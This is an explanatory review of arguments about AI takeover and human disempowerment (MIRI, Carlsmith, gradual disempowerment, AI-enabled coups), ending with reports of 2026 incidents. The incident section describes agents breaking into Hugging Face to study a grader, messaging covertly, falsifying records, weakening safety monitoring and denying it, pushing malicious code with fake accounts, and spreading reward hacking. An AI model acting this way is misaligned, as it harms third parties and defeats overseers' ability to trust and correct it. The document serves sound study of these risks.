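MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat present-day humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. A superintelligence would not declare war beforehand, and it could stay hidden or make itself indispensable until it was sure of winning.

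Carlsmith is less sure that intelligence brings this kind of control. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. The fate of chimpanzees does now depend on humans, as many writers point out, but human power also comes from culture and technology built up over many generations. A single untaught human would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

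Writing as a physicist, Kaveh (2026) accepts in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that misaligned superintelligence is possible. But he complains that writers on AI risk devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs to how AI would kill people. He argues that the physical world is full of delays, so predicting that a superintelligence would win requires explaining how, whereas in chess we can be certain the stronger player will win without knowing the moves. For example, moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. He also argues that a coordinated worldwide attack would be very hard to prepare in secret.

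MIRI concedes that faster thinking would not speed up everything equally, just as a car that was a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. But it argues that fast thinkers would plan like the designers of space probes, who run simulations so that they need few slow tests. They would also prefer to use very small machines or engineered microbes, which multiply quickly.

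Kaveh's objection is strong against any scenario in which AI kills everyone by a particular early date, but weaker against loss of control in general, because an AI that could persuade, pay or deceive people would not have to haul the material itself. How much it could achieve through people depends on how the world is organised at the time. Bales (2024) makes the related point in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that judging the likelihood of takeover requires answering empirical questions about the setting in which AI will operate, as well as about the technology.

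Even an AI that could win a war against humans might prefer to make a deal, because war destroys things both sides want. Standard economic models predict that rational opponents will usually bargain, however much their aims differ. Economists have known since David Ricardo that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from trading than from taking what it wants. Humans would also have no obvious way to hold an AI to a treaty as its power grew. Carlsmith thinks people might share power with misaligned AI for a time, but doubts the arrangement would be stable.

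### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. In the table, "planning AI" means AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what power would do for it.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Planning AI is possible and affordable | 65% | Progress may be slower than expected |
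| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Specialised tools may do the work instead |
| It is much harder to build planning AI that will not seek power than planning AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may work well |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may lead people to act in time |
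| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | People may still regain control |
| Their disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051). He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith's result is very sensitive to the two premises he put at 40%, one about how difficult it is to build safe systems and the other about whether a serious failure becomes permanent. Raising both to 80% makes the result 21%, and lowering both to 20% makes it 1.3%. Reasonable people could easily differ by that much when there is so little evidence. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and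 10% with his mood.

Events can also change the total. The first two premises, that people can build planning AI and have good reason to, both look far more likely than they did in 2021. Setting them to 100% nearly doubles the estimated risk, to 9.9%, without changing any assumption about how such systems would behave.

Some critics object to the whole method of multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. Yudkowsky calls it the "Multiple Stage Fallacy" when someone makes a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into many stages. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each additional premise lowers the combined probability. Ten premises at 90% each have a combined probability of about 35%.

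People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. Suppose someone is evenly torn between a world where controlling AI is hard, so that three premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and a world where it is easy, so that each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. If the first premise is true, that is strong evidence for the hard world, so the probability of the second should rise to 82%. If the first two are true, the probability of the third should rise to 89%. Someone who leaves both near 50% will underestimate the risk by almost two thirds.

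Carlsmith recognised both dangers. He also recognised that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false, which makes the product of their probabilities a lower bound. As a check, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. On the other hand, people who make a single overall guess can overlook how many things must all go wrong, and some outcomes do depend on a long chain of conditions.

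### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Kraus (2025) recalls in a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

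Part of the gap between 5% and 90% comes from different assumptions. Carlsmith's figure allows for the possibility that planning AI will not be feasible by 2070, or not worth building, while MIRI's assumes that the world continues towards superintelligence. If planning AI is feasible and tempting to build, Carlsmith's other premises give about 10%. The remaining disagreement is therefore between roughly 10% and 90%, and MIRI's figure is for extinction, which is a narrower outcome than disempowerment.

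Multiplying the probabilities of six premises gives 90% only if they average more than 98%. MIRI instead sees many separate routes to the same outcome, and thinks most of them become possible once an AI is much more intelligent than people and has the wrong goals. The AI might kill people to remove rivals or to use their resources. It might also kill them as a side effect, if its factories gave off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable.

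Carlsmith and MIRI differ most over what happens after a failure. Carlsmith distinguishes a failure that causes a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, from the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and gives a 40% chance that the first would lead to the second. He also expects a good number of smaller incidents beforehand, and market pressure, regulation and self-interest would push people to respond to them. On this view, societies could still learn to manage AI partly by responding to the harm it causes, as they did with coal smoke.

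According to MIRI, this kind of learning stops working once an AI becomes able to take over. Every earlier test happens while the AI is unable to do so, so no test can reveal what it will do when it can. Developers whose theory of the system was wrong would find out by losing control of it. MIRI therefore says developers would have to solve many of the problems "on the first critical try". The time available also matters. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* suggests that catastrophe could follow within three months or a year of the invention of AI that can do advanced science and engineering. Given decades, people could try various approaches and survive the failures.

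Carlsmith agrees that an AI with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release because rebellion was not yet worth the risk, so its good behavior would be weak evidence that it was safe. But he argues that some misaligned systems will have short-term aims, and some will act too early and fail. If AI improves gradually, developers could study those failures and use each trustworthy generation of systems to help check the next. MIRI doubts that this would work, because some of the problems do not appear in weaker systems and because it considers alignment research too complex to entrust to AI that is not yet aligned.

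Dung largely agrees with MIRI on this, but he structures his argument differently, using four premises: by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, someone will build it, some of it will be misaligned, and some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. He defines "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, so he needs no separate argument about who would win to conclude that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. He defends each premise but invites readers to supply their own probabilities.

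Dung also argues that there will be many critical tries. As methods spread and computing becomes cheaper, many companies and states will be able to build such systems, and a single failure could be enough for humans to lose control. If twenty developers each had an independent 95% chance of success, there would be about a 36% chance that all of them succeeded. An early, well-aligned AI might protect people from the later ones. Dung thinks this would require alignment to be fairly easy, lessons from weaker systems to carry over very well, the leading developer to be responsible, and its AI to be able to stop or defeat everyone else's.

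Dung's main argument excludes AIs that try to take over and fail, because his definition does not count them as capable. Much of Carlsmith's lower estimate depends on such failures serving as warnings. Dung discusses this as an objection, but doubts that the warnings would be enough. An AI that could do massive damage might also be able to work out that it should wait. Even after a clear warning, companies and armed forces would have the same reasons as before to build the next system.

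## Could people lose power for good without any AI turning against them?

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, most people could still end up powerless. This might happen gradually, as companies, governments and ordinary users handed more and more decisions to AI systems because they decided better or at lower cost. It might also happen suddenly, if a few people used their AI systems to seize a country.

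### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. Economies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper holds that this need, though less visible, influences institutions more than deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. If AI could do people's work, that influence would weaken. No large economy or state has ever been able to do without people, so it is hard to judge how much this influence matters.

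Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them little other work to move to. Employers can copy a trained AI for the price of computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Workers who expect machines to take over an occupation stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

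A government that watched only wages could be late to notice that people were losing power. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which machines gradually take over every task. Wages rise for much of the transition, because the tasks that still need people limit total output, and then collapse before automation is complete.

People could also grow richer while losing power. If people direct 95% of an economy and AI systems direct 5%, and the human part grows by 3% a year while the AI part grows by 10%, people would direct about 42% of the economy after fifty years and less than 3% after a hundred. By then, the human part would be nineteen times its original size. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better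 tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Governments have similar reasons to look after their citizens. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues credit mass education and the rule of law with helping to turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Their main evidence for what happens when states need their citizens less comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax take less part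 in politics.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to governments that would depend on taxes from AI, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent much of the oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Their citizens do lack a say in who governs. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work, so its example cannot show what a state that needed hardly anyone would do.

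Culture has always spread through human minds, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from one another's output could keep such an ideology going however much it hurt people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. AI companies have mostly suppressed it in their products, so people can still interrupt this process when they notice it.

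### Can one institution rescue another?

If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people whose taxes once funded the government would then depend on it for money, and officials could threaten to stop the payments. A law against manipulative AI content would likewise give officials more control over what people read. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both measures would make people more dependent on the state just as the state comes to need them less. Companies that profit from automation would also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

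In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people keep moving the problem from one part of society to another. When he says workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state will have less reason to do so, they answer that democratic culture will force it to. Each answer is reasonable alone, but they all rely on institutions that would be losing their need for people at the same time.

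The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have described how an economy might become completely independent of people. Companies automate their work to save time, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those answer faster. Eventually the companies supply one another, and none of them needs human workers or customers. Critch thinks this could lead to extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war, and put the chance of that at 50%, based on his own judgement.

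People might resist losing power. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include every feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it. People form movements, change their minds and fight, often because of what they expect to happen. A rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval before any superintelligence exists.

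This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and changes in public attitudes, but expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more people will try to get around it. Resistance would also have to come early. A general strike puts pressure on a government by stopping trains and closing hospitals, which it couldn't do if machines ran both.

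### Competition and the Culture

Buterin thinks competition would push people aside even if they wanted to stay in charge. A superintelligent machine knows more and thinks better than the human giving it orders, so he argues that civilisations "where humans take a back seat" would outperform those that insist on human control. For example, a company whose directors studied every decision for a week would lose business to one whose AI decided in a second. He adds that machines might also persuade people to give up control, just as he suspects an adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could eventually persuade the child to sign a paper setting the adult free. He concludes that humans could easily become pets, which is one reason he hopes people can merge with AI.

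While writing his essay, Buterin asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. He examines the Culture novels of Iain Banks, in which humans live well in a rich and peaceful interstellar society, but AI systems called Minds are completely in charge. Buterin quotes the critic Gavin Leech, who points out that even humans who appear to be heroes are usually carrying out a Mind's plan. One of the few exceptions, Zakalwe, matters because he will do immoral things that the Minds don't want to do. Leech also quotes the complaint that humans "need to be needed", but thinks this is true of only a few people, since most would choose the comforts.

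Leech may be right about what people want, but the Culture's citizens are comfortable because the Minds like them. If the Minds changed, the citizens could do nothing about it.

Nielsen finds the competition argument plausible but too broad. His counterexample is chess computers, since chess is very competitive and people still run it.

Unlike most work, chess has spectators who want to watch people play, and its organisers can exclude machines without losing anything to a rival. Correspondence chess, which allows players to consult computers, is more like business, because a player who refused to use one would soon lose. Nielsen's example suggests that people could keep control of activities they value because people do them, perhaps including courts and parliaments. It is less reassuring about armies and financial markets, where a side that excludes machines may lose to one that does not.

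People who build AI already describe this pressure. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who thinks organisations end up "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal. The writer Ruxandra Teslo reports that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. These are anecdotes, but they come from people in a position to slow down. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly rejected the idea of handing control to AI. Mowshowitz replies that they have no stable alternative, and that the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

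### Seizing power with machines that obey

Buterin notes that distance limited a ruler's reach until modern transport helped make the totalitarian empires of the 1940s possible. Rulers' attention has also been limited, because nobody could watch everyone. AI could remove that limit by interpreting the recordings that cameras and phones already make. A government could then let a protest go ahead and quietly arrest the participants afterwards. Dictators have also always depended on other people. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees in 2023, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

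Soldiers can also refuse orders, and even dictators have needed some public consent to start a war and more to continue it for months or years. Buterin imagines a dictator who gets drunk at ten in the evening, gets angry at insults on Twitter at eleven and sends a robot army across the border before midnight. Nielsen admits that he had largely overlooked how robot armies could remove these checks on war.

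Nielsen also finds it puzzling that Apple, Google and Microsoft behave much better than the East German secret police did, even though Apple knows far more about him than the secret police knew about East Germans. A company with the means to oppress people won't necessarily use them. But these companies have to deal with courts, competitors, and employees who can resign or talk to journalists, and a ruler with a loyal AI workforce might face none of these.

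*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how such a ruler might take over. It argues that plotters have traditionally needed the support of many soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI would remove this need. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only the president. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass the army's tests and reveal that loyalty only once the army depended on them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, propaganda and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues think a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy.

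Preventing AI-assisted coups conflicts with keeping AI obedient, because a robot soldier that always obeys is an ideal tool for a coup. Building it to refuse illegal orders restores something like a human soldier's conscience, but also gives a machine the ability to disobey. Davidson and colleagues favour rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, inspections for hidden loyalties, and more than one supplier for critical systems, all of which have to be in place before anyone tries to seize power.

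A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then keep the power for itself. Kulveit adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. The more of its army and civil service a country has automated, the fewer people a plotter has to win over.

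### Ownership, votes and advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment would affect everyone. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but notes that they would still own the shares, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition does not force anyone to give AI property, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profit. Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality, with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

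Ownership may protect people less well than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats kept much of their land, but the new fortunes came from factories. Property also depends on courts and police to enforce it, so owners would be relying on a state that may no longer need them.

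In a democracy, people who own little can still vote to tax those who own a lot. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents should act through a special type of company, uses this point to answer the objection that such companies would disempower people. It argues that humans will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute the profits to those who lose their jobs. A commenter on Kulveit's essay notes that rich countries already support millions of pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners have working relatives who care about them, and their governments still depend on those relatives.

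Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. That would be harmless if the systems gave honest advice in the voters' interest. Votes also protect people only while officials and soldiers carry out the result, so voting is a much stronger safeguard against a slow loss of power than against a coup.

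Honest AI advisers are probably the best safeguard the critics propose. Davidson asks how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies could all lose power if they had truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them. These leaders would be few in number, deal with one another repeatedly, and all have a strong interest in an agreement.

He then sketches a possible answer, in which about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies gradually stop selling candid ones, and governments prefer AI that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. Rival countries cannot agree to slow down because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems. People end up with AI that gives them a tiny part of what it produces and uses the rest for things no human values. Davidson found this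 story more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks it unlikely, because employees at AI companies would want the truth for themselves, and systems trained to be truthful where people can check them might also be truthful where people can't.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that giving everyone a personal AI adviser would not be enough to keep people in power. Companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Today a person who sues a large company faces more expensive lawyers, but a clever opponent can still outwit them because they are human. A cheap AI model would have little chance of outwitting a much stronger one. A company's AI systems could also work together more easily than millions of personal advisers with different aims. Kulveit thinks personal advisers would help somewhat,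 but that people would also need a state committed to preserving their power, and the state's reliability is itself in doubt.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might carry them out better than they could, much as a patient gains by leaving an operation to a surgeon. The comparison is weaker if people lose power for good, because patients choose their surgeon and can choose another next time.

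### What would make the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not count depending on AI, or temporarily handing it control, as permanent disempowerment if people still have a realistic way to regain their influence. Similarly, airline passengers who cannot fly the plane can still change the rules for airlines by voting.

Davidson thinks people would have a good chance of correcting gradual disempowerment because it would happen slowly. They would see the problem developing, understand it better than anyone can now, and have powerful AI to help. In a sudden takeover, they might find out too late. He is right that early losses would be reversible. A country could reopen its training colleges or ban AI from its courts, as long as enough people still knew how to do the work.

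The later losses would be harder to undo. After two generations without human engineers or administrators, switching off the AI systems might cut off the food supply. A country that restored human control on its own might also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could be those where citizens have the least power. Reversing the losses would need an international agreement, which is easiest to reach while the people who want it still have bargaining power.

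A dictatorship based on AI would have fewer of the weaknesses that ended earlier ones. In Romania in 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Robot soldiers with a fixed loyalty would not change sides, and after the ruler died they could enforce the same instructions for a successor. But a foreign power could still defeat the regime, or its own people might escape. The loss would be permanent for humanity only if such regimes covered the world. In 2002, Bostrom listed a repressive global regime among possible existential disasters, although a few humans would still be in charge of it.

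Past technologies have shifted power in similar ways. MacInnes and others, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argue that a seemingly beneficial invention can make people worse off if it helps unequal states defeat more equal ones, because under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Nielsen adds that organisations far larger than any person already direct much of what people do. For example, he thinks AI developers who justify their work by asking what would happen if China did it first have already given up a good deal of their agency. But every army, company and empire so far has depended on large numbers of people who could refuse, leave or rebel.

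## What do incidents, experiments and forecasts show so far?

AI systems repeatedly broke their makers' rules in 2026, and in July some of them attacked real companies and people. None came close to taking power. The incidents support two steps of the argument that AI could escape human control: that training can give AI the wrong aims, and that AI will gather access and resources to achieve its aims. They provide very little evidence about whether an AI could defeat humanity, and forecasts of such a catastrophe are too unreliable to answer that question.

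### What AI can do in late 2026

AI agents, models that plan and carry out many steps using software tools, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, a proof made with AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics since 1859. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose its experiments so well that it needed less than half the computing power that the best expert used on each task.

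AI is much less reliable at some everyday work. In November the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none of the models did any task to the standard it expects of its employees. The models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by humans. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than earlier ones but less useful in many ways.

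These results make it more plausible that AI can outperform people at the kinds of work that bring power, and that companies will build systems that pursue goals over long periods. They don't show whether those goals are the ones the developers intended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

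OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

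Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected an automatic grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

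This is some of the best evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to seek power. Nobody told the agents to collect passwords or take over another company's servers. They did so because access might help them pass a test, and some put their own tasks aside to gather whatever might be useful to the group. But OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, including searches for hidden files. The agents may have been repeating a habit from training as much as working out for themselves that power is useful.

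Some of their behaviour also does not fit the theory neatly. A system with a goal is expected to protect its own operation, yet agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that the others could learn from the results. They may have adopted the group's aim as their own. If so, people who want to predict what such agents will do would have to study the group as well as the individual model.

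The agents identified the attack as unethical and outside their task. One stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. OpenAI reports that some refused, and that a few took destructive action to stop others from copying private data.

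That 90% does not measure how OpenAI's models behave in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. As far as METR could tell, the intended target was the automatic grader, not people. That is only mildly reassuring, because human investigators depend on the same records.

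METR's team had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, even though about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without disclosing it. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

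The incident also did not test whether AI could keep power once people tried to take it back. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators that METR had identified had ended, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack faded.

### OpenAI's other cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to a later count in Fortune. Agents had also left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers had pieced it together, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said in a statement that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already reported, and that AI developers had no clear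 standard for what to disclose (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). No American law required it to report the episode. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst, according to Fortune (2026).

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are closer to what the takeover argument predicts. ABC News reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. A system that weakens its own monitoring is harder to correct. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, so these cases can't establish a motive.

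The number of published cases is also a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how hard companies look for misbehaviour and how much of it they disclose. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 incidents taken from public documents come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which probably reflects Anthropic's openness at least as much as its models' behaviour.

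### A test that reached a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models, having deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its Claude Mythos 5 model.

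In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to push for the code's approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer noticed the problem, the model called it an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

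Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters, so the attack might have been a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and added facts to its summary of its earlier work, each suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

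Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. Its mistakes about the evidence all supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed it to continue. The model could state the rule correctly and still break it, which supports the claim that training does not guarantee the intended aims. However, the researchers think its underlying motive was probably to finish the assigned task, and they found no sign of a hidden long-term plan. The case therefore gives little support to the theory that a capable AI would want lasting power for itself.

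They also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs, and three of those were newer Anthropic models.

Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the improvement. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in Mythos 5's written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in that of its successors. MIRI's warning that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of safety now applies to actual test results. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it believed the targets were real, since in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were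 fabricated.

AISI said its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, according to The Record. An error in some of the challenges put the only intended route off-limits, and Mythos 5 tried that route in 7 of 10 such runs. Much of the trouble at OpenAI also followed an impossible task with no easy way to give up.

Serious incidents seem to be rare outside such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' work, which found nothing as severe as four cases the company already knew about. All four occurred in hacking tests from a single outside partner, which had told the models that they had no internet access when they did. Dividing four by 481 million would not measure the risk, because few of those records can have involved a model that was stuck on a hacking task with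 real targets in reach.

### How common is cheating, and does it spread?

In the Hugging Face incident, cheating seemed to pass from one agent to another. Sumer Vaid tested whether cheating spreads this way in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a set of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests for checking their code was faulty. They could honestly submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. Agents cheated if they wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

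When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid found that the gap came from a single sentence that only the teams had received, telling them that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 (44%) cheated. That sentence therefore had a larger effect than working in a team.

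Seeing other agents cheat had a much stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar among agents working on mathematics problems. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the checker. A shared library stored the proofs automatically, and other agents came across them while looking for good techniques.

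These results matter because the takeover argument involves many copies of an AI working at once, and because developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI. If one agent's misconduct leads others to misbehave, a thousand agents provide much less protection than a thousand independent checks. The cheating was petty, though, and copying a trick for passing a test does not show that agents would join a plot against people.

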